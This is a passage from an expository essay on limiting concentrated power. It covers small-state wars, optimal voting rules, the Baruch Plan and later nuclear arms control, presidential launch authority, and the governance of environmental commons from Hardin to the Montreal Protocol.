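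Small states fought one another too. Small and Singer could identify who attacked first in 49 wars between states. At least 21 of these were between minor powers, with the attacker winning 14 and losing 7, compared with 8 wars between major powers. Bulgaria fought four wars between states and was on the attacking side in all of them. There were many more minor powers than major ones, so each minor power was still less likely to fight. But the list also makes small states look more peaceful, because it leaves out civil wars, wars with few deaths and most states with fewer than 500,000 people, the size Kohr liked best.

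Wars fought by small states could also do enormous harm relative to their populations. Paraguay, with at most a few hundred thousand inhabitants, went to war with Brazil in 1864 and soon with Argentina and Uruguay as well. Its rulers attacked a coalition they had no hope of matching, and by some estimates the country had lost more than half its people when the war ended in 1870.

Large states have stayed at peace with one another more than Kohr's theory would suggest. According to Levy (2017), in *War and Peace*, wars between great powers have become steadily rarer but more severe. The severity supports Kohr, but the rarity is harder for his theory to explain. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013) links the recent peace among major powers with nuclear weapons, which Kohr could count as a very strong controlling power of the kind he distrusted. The same paper notes that neighbouring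 states have been much more likely to fight than distant ones. Breaking up large countries creates more neighbours, and in the model of Alesina and Spolaore, in *Conflict, Defense Spending and the Number of Nations*, it can increase the number of regional conflicts. Kohr expected many little wars but thought they would do less harm in total, and counting great-power wars or regional conflicts cannot settle whether he was right.

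A more careful version of Kohr's theory separates the capabilities of powerful states from their character. In *Major Powers and Militarized Conflict*, Chiba, Martinez Machain and Reed (2014) used data from 1870 to 2001 to test whether major powers fight more because they have greater capabilities or because they respond differently to the same circumstances. Observable factors such as capabilities explained most of the difference in how often they fight, which is consistent with Kohr's view that strong nations aren't more wicked by nature.

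Their model does not support Kohr's idea of an explosion, however. Two states dispute a prize worth 1. The first demands a share, and the second either accepts or fights. The first knows what a war would cost itself but not what it would cost its rival, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The first state's best demand leads to war with a probability of (1 − its own cost) ÷ 2. If a war would cost it 0.6 of the prize, the risk is 20%. If a war would cost it only 0.2, the risk is 40%. Its chance of winning does not affect the risk, so long as it isn't already demanding the whole prize, because a stronger state asks for more and a weaker rival gives up more. The risk of war therefore rises gradually as the cost to the first state falls, with no critical point, while superior strength mainly improves the terms. Kohr looked for wars, so he missed the cases in which the stronger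 side imposes its will without one.

If nations attack when nobody can stop them, attackers should usually win. Lindley and Schildkraut found that attackers won 55% of 79 large wars between states from 1815 to 1991, but only 33% of the 23 since 1945. Leaders evidently misjudge their strength often, whereas Kohr treated such errors as slight deviations from a physical law. But the low success rate exaggerates how badly leaders judge, because victims who are sure to lose may give in without fighting, so the wars that do break out are disproportionately those whose outcome was in doubt.

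### The price of agreement

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock ask how many people should have to agree before a group may act, leaving aside whether power corrupts. In the chapter "A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions", they imagine someone choosing a voting rule before knowing which decisions will come up or whether they will be on the winning side.

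Such a person faces two costs. One is the harm a decision does to people outside the coalition that made it. Buchanan and Tullock imagine a town in which any resident can order road repairs at the taxpayers' expense. If a repair costs $1,000, split equally among 100 owners, an owner who would gain $11 will order it because their share is only $10. Under majority rule, 51 owners who each gain $11 can still push the repair through, though it is worth only $561 in total. If all 100 must agree, no owner can be made worse off.

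The other cost, of reaching agreement, grows as the rule requires more people to agree, and it rises steeply near unanimity. In the chapter *The Costs of Decision-Making*, Buchanan and Tullock explain that a coalition which needs only some of the voters can replace a stubborn member. When everyone's consent is necessary, each voter can hold out for most of the gain. The best rule has the lowest sum of the two costs, and Buchanan and Tullock saw nothing special about a bare majority. Where a decision could do severe damage, as when it changes people's property rights, they expected a rational person to insist on something close to unanimity. Some towns, for example, let 20% of neighbouring owners block a change in how someone may use a piece of land.

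A simple formula, which is not theirs, makes the trade-off concrete. Let x be the share of voters who must agree, S the harm at stake, and c the cost of getting everybody's agreement. Suppose that the expected harm is S(1 − x)² and the cost of agreement is cx². The best rule minimises

S(1 − x)² + cx².

The sum stops falling where −2S(1 − x) + 2cx = 0, which gives x = S/(S + c). With c fixed at 100, x = S/(S + 100).

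| Harm at stake, S | Best share, x | Total cost at the best share | Total cost under a bare majority (x = 50%) | Total cost if 90% must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 50 | 50 | 82 |
| 400 | 80% | 80 | 125 | 85 |
| 900 | 90% | 90 | 250 | 90 |

The required share rises with the stakes, but not in proportion, since it can never pass 100%. Requiring 90% for a minor matter wastes only 32, while deciding the gravest matter by a bare majority wastes 160. A two-thirds rule, like the one for overriding an American president's veto, is right when the harm at stake is twice the cost of agreement.

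### When delay costs as much as abuse

These results depend on c staying at 100 while S grows. If delay becomes more harmful as fast as S grows, so that both are 900, the best share is 50% again. If c rises to 3,600, the share falls to 20%. This is the argument for emergency powers. When an army is crossing the border, a mistaken order could be disastrous, but so could a week of negotiation. Buchanan and Tullock noted that dictatorship would be the most efficient rule if only the time and effort of deciding mattered, and the Romans accepted a similar arrangement for limited periods.

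The formula also suggests how to limit such powers. Delay can do great harm in the first days of an emergency. After some weeks it does less, because the legislature has had time to meet and argue, but the possible harm from unchecked power is as great as before. If S, the harm from unchecked power, stays at 900 and c, the harm from delay, falls from 900 to 100, the required share should rise from 50% to 90%. South Africa's constitution has a milder version of this rule. A simple majority of the National Assembly can extend a state of emergency once, but later extensions need 60%. The formula can't supply an honest estimate of c, and a ruler who wants a free hand has every reason to exaggerate it.

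The smooth rise in the required share also depends on the shape of the two curves. Nguyen (2024) showed in *The Ambiguity of Determining the Optimal Majority* that if both curves bend the other way, the best rule is at one extreme, either unanimity or leaving people to act on their own. Several rules can also tie for best. Replacing the squares in the formula with straight lines, S(1 − x) + cx, has a similar effect. Unanimity is best if S is greater than c, requiring no agreement is best if S is smaller, and all rules are equally good if the two are equal. As long as c stays fixed, raising the stakes never lowers the required share, but the share may rise in a single jump.

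Votes also protect people only if cast freely. Nguyen observes that Communist parties passed proposals almost unanimously, and attributes this partly to the severe consequences members faced for opposing the party line. Buchanan and Tullock warned that their reasoning doesn't apply where a dominant group can expect to stay in power, since its members have no reason to accept a rule that protects everyone else.

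Unanimity also does not help people who have no vote. If every landowner along a stretch of river agrees to dump waste into it, the harm in the model is zero, even if the waste harms towns downstream.

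## Nuclear weapons and the attempt at international control, from 1945

By 1957, when Kohr compared power to uranium, governments had already failed to agree on who should control uranium itself. In November 1945, three months after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada declared that the atomic bomb was an unprecedented means of destruction, that there was no adequate military defence against it and that no country could keep a monopoly of it. In December the Soviet Union agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy, which the General Assembly set up in January 1946.

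Earlier bans on particular weapons had mostly relied on governments' promises. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), no other weapon of the 1940s attracted proposals for international bodies as powerful as those suggested for the atomic bomb. The paper attributes this partly to the fear of atomic war and partly to lobbying by scientists who had worked on the bomb.

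### Why inspectors would not be enough

The American plan came from five consultants to the State Department: the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, three company executives, and David Lilienthal, who ran a federal power agency and chaired the group. They reported in March 1946 to a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, so historians call the result the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

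In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) unanimously rejected the idea they had started with, that countries would promise not to make bombs and international inspectors would check. Their main reason was the rivalry between nations. As long as each country ran its own atomic plants under such a promise, they thought, mutual fear would put more pressure on inspectors than any technical skill could withstand. The technology made this worse, because making reactor fuel and making bombs involve mostly the same steps. Either way, a country mines uranium, then enriches it (raises the share of uranium-235, the kind that sustains an explosion) or turns some of it into plutonium in a reactor. Inspectors at a lawful plant would have to work out what its owners meant to do with the product, or prove that some of it had gone missing.

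The Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946 cited an estimate that a single enrichment plant of the wartime type would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as meters. It argued that few able scientists would want a job looking for bad faith, and that inspectors who did no research of their own would soon fail to recognise new ways of making bomb material. A government that suspected its neighbour of cheating would also have a reason to start a secret programme of its own.

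### Making the mine itself illegal

The consultants proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium. It would run the mines, the enrichment plants and the reactors that made plutonium, and it alone would do research on atomic explosives.

Ownership by the Authority would make cheating easier to detect. If only the Authority may mine uranium, anybody else's mine is a violation, whatever its stated purpose, and other countries need not wait for evidence of a bomb. A plant that should not exist is much easier to detect than a lawful plant's diversion of 1% of its output.

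The consultants wanted to leave everything else to governments and companies, and drew the line partly by quantity. Anyone could use radioactive tracers in medicine. Small research reactors would need only a licence, because they held and produced too little material for a weapon. Even large power reactors could stay under national control if they burned fuel that the Authority had "denatured", or mixed with something that made it useless in a bomb. The consultants estimated that a government that seized the fuel from one such reactor would need two or three years to make a few weapons from it. They expected the line between safe and dangerous activities to move as knowledge grew, and wanted the Authority to keep redrawing it.

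Denaturing was the weak point. Within weeks, a Department of State press notice, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), announced that scientists from the bomb project had met to consider how much safety it gave. Zaidi and Dafoe say that it does not work as people then believed. Uranium-235 diluted with ordinary uranium can't be used in bombs until somebody enriches it again, but no method works as well for plutonium. Without denaturing, the Authority would have had to run many of the power reactors as well, or inspect them heavily.

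An agency that held all the world's bomb material would itself have been a formidable concentration of power. Barnard and colleagues suggested that a UN body, perhaps the Security Council, should oversee it much as congressional committees oversee federal agencies. Their stronger safeguard was to spread the agency's plants and stockpiles among the nations, so that if one country seized those on its soil, the others could seize theirs. Each would hold back because none could gain a lead, a form of mutual restraint that the political scientist Daniel Deudney later developed into a theory. But the plan would have put plants capable of making bomb material into countries that had none.

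### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. In his speech to the UN commission on 14 June 1946, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch kept the Authority but added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for anyone who made a bomb, seized a plant or obstructed the Authority. Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto such a punishment, and Baruch wanted to remove the veto in these cases. He estimated that a country that seized an international plant might need only twelve months to build a bomb, compared with several years for one starting from nothing, and he thought that left no time for debate. His argument was close to Hobbes's complaint that the right to obstruct under divided government is fatal in an emergency.

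Baruch also said that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only once the controls were working. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the plan began with a survey of Soviet uranium, so the Americans could have learned what they wanted and then withdrawn. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, complained that the Soviet Union held only two cards, its uranium reserves and the state of its research, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to play.

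Five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with disarmament first.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the dangerous plants | the Authority | the Authority | each government |
| When the United States gives up its bombs | at a stage to be negotiated | when controls are working | within three months of the treaty taking effect |
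| Who punishes violators | other states, once they see the warning signs | the UN, with no veto | each state under its own laws, and the Security Council with the veto |

Gromyko's critics answered that bans without controls had failed. According to *Soviet's Proposal*, a newspaper report in Papers Past, the Dutch delegate cited the bans on poisoning wells and on dum-dum bullets, and added that the major states had gone on researching poison gas after thirty countries signed a protocol against its use in 1925. The gas example damages Gromyko's case less than the delegate supposed. Italy used gas in Ethiopia and Japan used it in China, but the European armies held large stocks throughout the Second World War and did not use them in battle. Each side could have retaliated in kind, which was impossible against the only country with an atomic bomb.

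### Ten votes to none

Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought Baruch's fight over the veto was pointless, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond however they liked, including by going to war, without a Security Council vote. That seems right for a violation by the United States or the Soviet Union. The veto would have mattered more if the violator were a small country protected by a great power.

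The veto also protected the Soviet Union from being outvoted. When the commission adopted its report at the end of December 1946, ten members voted for Baruch's proposals and none against, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Votes in a body without a veto would probably have gone much the same way. The plan still needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it, and OSTI's *international control*, a US Energy Department history, calls it a dead letter by early 1947.

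Stalin had softened his position slightly during the autumn. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes documents in which a Soviet scientific adviser warned in October that the delegation appeared to oppose all verification. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection bodies. But he had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Gromyko said forty years later that he was sure Stalin would never have given up the bomb, and that Stalin understood that Truman would not give up his either.

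Zaidi and Dafoe argue that removing any one cause of the failure would not have saved the plan. They stress that, even with good will, any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed the Soviet Union's secrets to a rival that already had the bomb. American officials also saw little need to compromise. Many expected to keep the monopoly for years, and a joke in Washington held that the Russians could not deliver a bomb in a suitcase because they did not know how to make a suitcase. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. By Zaidi and Dafoe's figures, the number of warheads rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959.

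They also warn that this is a single case. It provides little evidence about whether international ownership could have worked if negotiations had started before anybody had a bomb, or after both sides did.

### The bargain of 1968

Governments eventually built something much closer to the arrangement the consultants had rejected. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy and sends inspectors to plants that belong to governments and companies. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It defines the nuclear powers as the five states that had exploded a bomb before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. They promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspection, and in return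 they keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, including enrichment.

The results have been better than Barnard and colleagues would have predicted. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s. Today nine do, the five recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty plus Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991. The treaty is not the only reason so few countries have the bomb, since bombs are expensive and American protection gave countries such as West Germany and Japan less reason to want their own.

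The treaty's failures are the kind the consultants expected. Iraq was a member in good standing while it ran a secret enrichment programme, which inspectors uncovered only after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty, and it tested a bomb three years later.

### Eight kilograms

To judge how much missing material should worry inspectors, the IAEA uses a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which somebody might be able to make one bomb after allowing for losses in manufacture. It is 8 kg for plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 20% or more, and 75 kg of uranium-235 in less enriched material. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and some American physicists have argued that the thresholds should be lowered because a skilled designer could use far less.

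The checks are also stricter for material that is closer to use in a weapon. Inspectors aim to detect the loss of a significant quantity within about a month if it is separated plutonium, within three months if the plutonium is still in spent fuel, and within a year if it is low-enriched uranium. Countries with very little material face much lighter inspection. The thresholds have a physical basis, which makes them easier to defend than a limit on something less directly dangerous, such as the training compute of an AI model.

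But a fixed threshold gets harder to enforce as plants grow. Suppose a plant extracts plutonium from 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, and 1% of the fuel is plutonium, so the plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. A 1% standard error in its yearly accounts would be 80 kg. A theft would have to be about 3.3 times the standard error, or roughly 260 kg, to be detected 95% of the time with false alarms in only 5% of years without a theft.

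| | Small plant | Large plant |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium handled per year | 80 kg | 8,000 kg |
| Standard error of the accounts (1%) | 0.8 kg | 80 kg |
| Smallest theft the accounts reliably reveal | 2.6 kg | 264 kg |
| In significant quantities | 0.3 | 33 |

Accounting that works for the small plant could fail to detect the loss of enough plutonium for 33 bombs at the large one. The IAEA therefore adds cameras, seals and more frequent measurements, which reduce this problem but do not eliminate it. The plan the consultants proposed in 1946 would have had the same measurement errors, but the people running the plant would have worked for the Authority.

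Iran shows another problem with leaving the plants in national hands. By June 2025 it had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which contains about 264 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. No power station needs uranium of that grade, but the treaty sets no limit on enrichment for peaceful purposes, so other governments had to argue about Iran's intentions. That month the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement, mainly over unexplained nuclear material at undeclared sites. Israel started bombing the next day, and the United States joined in nine days later. Under the rule proposed in 1946, Iran's enrichment plant would have been a violation as soon as it was discovered, more than twenty years earlier. The bombing also supports what Lippmann and Wallace said about the veto, because neither Israel nor the United States waited for the Security Council.

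### Ceilings on two arsenals

The treaty did little to restrain the countries that already had the bomb. In Moscow in 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to limit their long-range forces. That agreement froze the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads, which were harder to count, so both sides competed by fitting several warheads to each missile. The world total of warheads kept rising, to about 70,000 in 1986.

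Later treaties limited the number of warheads. START I (1991) allowed each side 6,000 long-range warheads by its counting rules, and New START (2010) allowed 1,550, on no more than 700 missiles and bombers. By early 2025 the world total had fallen to about 12,200, including retired warheads awaiting dismantlement, and Russia and the United States owned 87% of them. Treaties account for only part of this decline. In 1991 President Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev each announced the withdrawal of thousands of short-range weapons without a treaty, and the end of the Cold War had removed much of the reason for keeping them.

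New START allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, though it said it would keep to the limits, and the treaty expired in February 2026. *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), an editorial by Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, describes how President Trump declined Vladimir Putin's offer to keep observing the central limits while the two sides negotiated a successor. Secretary of State Marco Rubio wanted a new kind of arms control that would include China. In September a Kremlin spokesman said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

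On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, declared that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) noted that they set no timetable and announced no arms talks, and that Putin said nobody would be forced to comply. Kimball pointed out that the three countries have held a formal dialogue on nuclear matters with Britain and France since 2010, without tangible results. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, argued more harshly that the three leaders agreed on little except that none of them should answer to anyone.

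No treaty now limits the size of the American or Russian arsenal. Both countries could add hundreds of stored warheads to their existing missiles much faster than they could build new missiles. Kimball wants the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty to freeze their forces while they negotiate. China has long refused three-way reduction talks because its arsenal is so much smaller. It had about 600 warheads in early 2025, against roughly 3,700 in the American stockpile and 4,300 in the Russian one, and a freeze would hold it to about a sixth or a seventh of their totals. Stalin's government had a similar objection to Baruch's plan. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that people looking for lessons about AI conclude from 1946 that rivals will not accept a plan that locks in another country's lead. Equal ceilings would not lock in a lead,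 but a ceiling of 1,550 would let China more than double its arsenal.

### One person's order

These limits all restrain states from outside. Inside the United States, the president can order a nuclear attack alone, and no law requires the president to consult anybody. The president has no colleague who could obstruct the order, as one Roman consul could obstruct the other. The officers who receive the order confirm that it comes from the president, but they have no authority to judge whether it is wise. Lower down, the military requires at least two people for every step, from maintaining a warhead to launching a missile, because it does not trust any one person to act alone.

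The arrangement dates from Truman, who took the decision away from the generals after Nagasaki. Its defenders mainly cite the need for speed. A missile from Russia would arrive in about 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the coast could take half that time or less. After the warning and the briefing, a president who wanted to launch American land-based missiles before they were destroyed might have less than ten minutes to decide. Defenders also argue that deterrence depends on an enemy being certain that somebody will answer an attack. If a launch needed several people's consent, an enemy might hope to prevent a response by killing or confusing one of them first.

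One argument against letting the president alone order a nuclear strike is that presidents can be mistaken, ill or drunk. In November 1979 a training tape made American warning screens show a full-scale Soviet attack, and officers took several minutes to establish that it was false. James Schlesinger, the defence secretary during President Nixon's last days in office, later said he had told commanders to check with him before carrying out any unusual order, though he had no legal power to stop one. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but at a Senate hearing in 2017 a former commander of the nuclear forces, Robert Kehler, could not say exactly what would happen if they did.

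The argument from speed applies only when missiles are already on the way. If the president wants to use nuclear weapons first, there is usually time to ask somebody. In the earlier formula for voting rules, the harm from a mistaken order is enormous in both cases, but the harm from delay is high when missiles are on the way and may be low when they are not. Most reform proposals therefore deal with first use. A bill that Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu first introduced in 2016 would forbid a first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised one. The scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman instead proposed requiring the defence secretary to certify that the order is genuine and the attorney general to certify that it is legal. Congress has not adopted either proposal.

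The best argument against the Markey-Lieu bill is that it could weaken the deterrent that protects American allies. The United States has long threatened to use nuclear weapons first if a conventional invasion were about to overwhelm an ally, and an invader might doubt that threat if carrying it out required an act of Congress. Reformers can answer that a president's threat to risk American cities for Seoul or Tallinn is already hard to believe, and that a supporting vote of Congress in a crisis would make it more believable. Nobody has good evidence on which effect is larger.

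A third proposal would require one more official, such as the vice president or the Speaker of the House, to agree. This could cover retaliation too, if any of several people could give the second consent. Suppose officers can reach any given official in time 95% of the time. Requiring the consent of one particular official would block a justified order once in 20 attempts, while accepting consent from any one of five would block it about once in three million. The second figure assumes that failures to reach the five are independent, which they would not be if all five were in Washington when the missiles landed. The official's independence from the president also matters. The president can dismiss the defence secretary or the attorney general at any moment, and would probably have chosen them for loyalty, but cannot dismiss the vice president or the Speaker.

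## Limits on humanity's effect on nature, 1968 to 1992

In the late 1960s, biologists, economists and philosophers began to argue that humanity's combined power over nature needed limits. Every proposal to limit the president's nuclear authority adds somebody who can refuse an order, but that kind of check doesn't work here, because billions of people farm, fish, burn fuel and have children without anybody ordering them to.

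### The herdsman's sums

The best-known account of the problem is *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), by the American biologist Garrett Hardin. It describes a pasture open to everybody, an example that the British economist William Forster Lloyd had used in 1833. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps everything it earns but bears only a fraction of the harm, because the extra grazing affects all the animals on the pasture. The herdsmen therefore keep adding animals until they ruin the pasture.

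Suppose that ten herdsmen share a pasture and that an animal sells for £100 minus £1 for every animal grazing there, because crowded animals are thinner. With five animals each, they sell all 50 for £50 apiece and each herdsman earns £250, the most they can all earn. If one of them adds a sixth, all 51 animals sell for £49 and he earns £294, a gain of £44. The other nine lose £5 each, or £45 in total, so adding the animal benefits him but leaves the group £1 worse off.

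| Animals per herdsman | Price of each animal | Each herdsman earns | What one herdsman gains by adding another |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | £50 | £250 | £44 |
| 6 | £40 | £240 | £33 |
| 7 | £30 | £210 | £22 |
| 8 | £20 | £160 | £11 |
| 9 | £10 | £90 | £0 |

The herdsmen stop at nine animals each, earning £90 instead of £250. If one conscientious herdsman kept only five, he would earn £70 and each of the others £126. Hardin distrusted appeals to conscience because the people who ignore them benefit.

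Dispersing power, which Kohr recommended as the cure for its concentration, makes this problem worse. A single owner of the pasture would keep 50 animals, because he would bear all the damage. Ten owners keep 90 between them, and 99 owners would each keep one and sell it for £1.

Hardin's remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected". He noted that society does not rely on the conscience of bank robbers, and he thought taxes could work as well as prohibitions. In the example, a tax of £45 on every animal beyond the fifth would wipe out the £44 gain, and all ten herdsmen would vote for it. But Hardin's main subject was population, and he wanted people to give up the freedom to decide how many children to have. Many people would never agree to that, so only the majority would have consented to the coercion. China's government did not ask for couples'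 consent when it began limiting most urban couples to one child around 1980. Hardin also admitted that officials with such powers need watching, and he called for "corrective feedbacks" to keep them honest, but he left others to invent them.

### A model of the whole world

*The Limits to Growth* (1972) examines where growth would lead on a planet with fixed limits. Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote it for the Club of Rome, a group of industrialists, scientists and officials. Their computer model, World3, linked population, food, industrial production, pollution and non-renewable resources. In the model, industry grows exponentially because factories produce more factories. As the best ores and fuels run out, industry uses more of its output to extract the rest, until it can no longer replace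 worn-out machinery. Industrial output falls first, then food production, which depends on fertiliser and tractors, and then population. Growth overshoots the limit because the damage appears years after its cause.

When use of a resource keeps growing, larger reserves delay its exhaustion by relatively little. A stock that would last 250 years at today's rate of use lasts only about 71 years if use grows by 3% a year (ln(1 + 0.03 × 250) ÷ 0.03), and doubling the stock adds only 21 years. When the researchers doubled the resources in World3, pollution caused the collapse instead. In the model, a stable world required halting the growth of both population and industry, and policies that achieved this when started in 1975 no longer worked when delayed until 2000.

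Economists objected that World3 has no prices. When copper becomes scarce, its price rises, so people use less of it and look for substitutes. Turner (2008) pointed out in *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality* that the book did not predict a collapse before 2000, although others have mocked it for predicting one that never came. He found that the standard run, which ends in collapse during the twenty-first century, matched data for 1970 to 2000 better than the alternatives did.

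Herrington (2021), in *Update to limits to growth*, compared newer data with four scenarios and found that two fitted best. Growth stops in both, but one ends in a collapse caused by pollution, while in the other rapid technical progress keeps the decline moderate. Herrington could not tell which fitted better, because for several variables the scenarios separate only after 2020. Nebel (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, suggested that Herrington and Turner may have reached different answers partly because they used different versions of the model. These comparisons show that World3 got the broad trends of the first fifty years right, but they can't yet show that a collapse is coming. Simply extending the trends of the 1960s might have done nearly as well over those fifty years.

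### Jonas and the bad forecast

In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), Hans Jonas asked what people should do when they can't know which forecast is right. He argued that older systems of ethics dealt with people who lived near one another at the same time. A Greek sailor could not do lasting harm to the sea, so nobody needed a duty to protect it. The effects of modern technology spread across the planet, build up over generations and often can't be undone. Jonas held that such power creates a duty by itself. His model was a parent, who must care for a newborn because the child is in the parent's power, even though the child can offer nothing in return. He argued that future people are equally helpless, so the living must not endanger the survival of a genuinely human life on Earth.

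This duty differs from Lazar's, in which the powerful owe a justification to the people they affect. Future people can't hear a justification or reject it, so Jonas needed a rule that the living could apply on their behalf. He proposed that when experts disagree about the distant effects of a great undertaking, the bad forecast should count for more than the good one. He reasoned that people may gamble with their own lives, but nobody may risk humanity's existence in the hope of improving its condition. He added that evolution can tolerate mistakes because it moves in small steps, whereas technology takes large ones and leaves little time to correct them.

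Jonas's rule is hard to apply because every option has bad forecasts. If the worst forecast for nuclear power is a poisoned continent, the worst forecast for doing without it may be a ruined climate, and the rule then forbids both building reactors and refusing to build them. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made this objection to precautionary rules in general in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Jonas limited his rule to threats to humanity's existence or to what makes life human, which excludes most hazards. But a pessimist can imagine a path from almost any invention to extinction, and Jonas gave no clear test of how likely the path must be.

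The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN conference in 1992, contains a milder rule. Where serious or irreversible damage threatens, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective" measures. The word "cost-effective" limits how much precaution the rule requires, but it also brings back the weighing of costs and benefits that Jonas wanted to rule out when everything was at stake.

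### Heilbroner's strong state and Ostrom's villages

The American economist Robert Heilbroner doubted that people would agree to the coercion Hardin wanted. In *An Inquiry into the Human Prospect* (1974), he argued that environmental limits would force industrial growth to stop. Growth had let governments help the poor without taking from the rich, so he expected its end to sharpen the struggle between them. He also thought few people would give up comforts for descendants they would never meet. He concluded that only governments with much more authority than existing democracies had could impose the sacrifices, and he imagined societies with something like religious faith and military discipline. He disliked this conclusion but, like Hobbes, thought the alternative was worse.

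He assumed that a government with so much power would use it to protect nature. The Soviet Union did not have to win over voters, and from the 1960s its planners diverted the Aral Sea's two feeder rivers to irrigate cotton. By 1990 the sea, once the fourth-largest lake in the world, had lost nearly half its area.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom raised the different problem that a distant authority may not know who is breaking the rules. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described a game in which two herders each choose restraint or overgrazing. If both show restraint, they earn 10 each, and if both overgraze, they earn nothing. If only one overgrazes, that herder earns 11 and the other loses 1. An agency that fines every overgrazer 2 removes the incentive to overgraze, because overgrazing beside a restrained neighbour then earns 9, less than the 10 earned by restraint.

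Now suppose that the agency judges correctly only 70% of the time, so it fines 70% of overgrazers and 30% of innocent herders. If his neighbour shows restraint, a herder earns 10 − 0.6 = 9.4 by doing the same and 11 − 1.4 = 9.6 by overgrazing, so both herders overgraze again. With a fine of 2, the agency has to be right more than 75% of the time. Raising the fine to 10 would lower the required accuracy to just above 55%, but at that accuracy the agency would fine nearly half of the innocent herders.

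Neighbours often know who is cheating without an agency to tell them. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule recorded in 1517 barred anyone from sending more cows to the high pasture than he could feed through the winter. The official who fined offenders kept half the money, so he had a reason to look for them. Ostrom studied similar arrangements in Japanese villages and in Spanish and Philippine irrigation systems, some of them centuries old, along with several that had failed. She drew eight design principles from the ones that lasted, but not all of them apply to something like the atmosphere.

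| Ostrom's principle | At global scale |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | Fails: nobody can shut a country out of the atmosphere |
| Rules that fit local conditions | Possible: countries can meet a common limit in different ways |
| Most people affected can help change the rules | Mostly fails: future people have no vote, and most living people have little say |
| Monitors who are users or answer to them | Can work: instruments can detect many gases from a distance |
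| Penalties that start small and rise with repeated offences | Weak: no authority can make a powerful state pay a fine |
| Quick, cheap ways of settling disputes | Weak: states can often refuse to go before an international court |
| Outside authorities respect the users' right to organise | Does not apply: there is no government above the states |
| For large systems, small organisations nested inside larger ones | Can work: national laws can carry out a treaty |

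The lasting systems Ostrom studied had between 50 and 15,000 users. They show that users can govern a commons, but not how often users succeed, because she chose many of the systems for having survived. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor-Tomás later reviewed 91 studies of other cases and found good support for her design principles. Hardin conceded in 1998 that he should have written about an "unmanaged" commons. In 1999, Ostrom and four colleagues warned in *Revisiting the Commons* that humanity has only one planet to experiment on, so it cannot learn from others' failures as villages can. They also noted that a treaty binds only the states that accept it, which lets reluctant states bargain for special privileges.

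### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best evidence that states can manage a global commons. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in refrigerators and spray cans, are so stable that they drift intact into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, passes it to a loose oxygen atom and then reacts with another ozone molecule, so a single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of them. The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light, and the UN's Ozone Secretariat lists skin cancer, cataracts and crop damage among the risks of losing it.

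In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. Governments adopted the protocol on 16 September 1987, while research aircraft were still collecting the measurements that tied this "ozone hole" to chlorine. The governments acted on the bad forecast before the proof was complete, as Jonas would have wanted, though the measures were modest and reversible.

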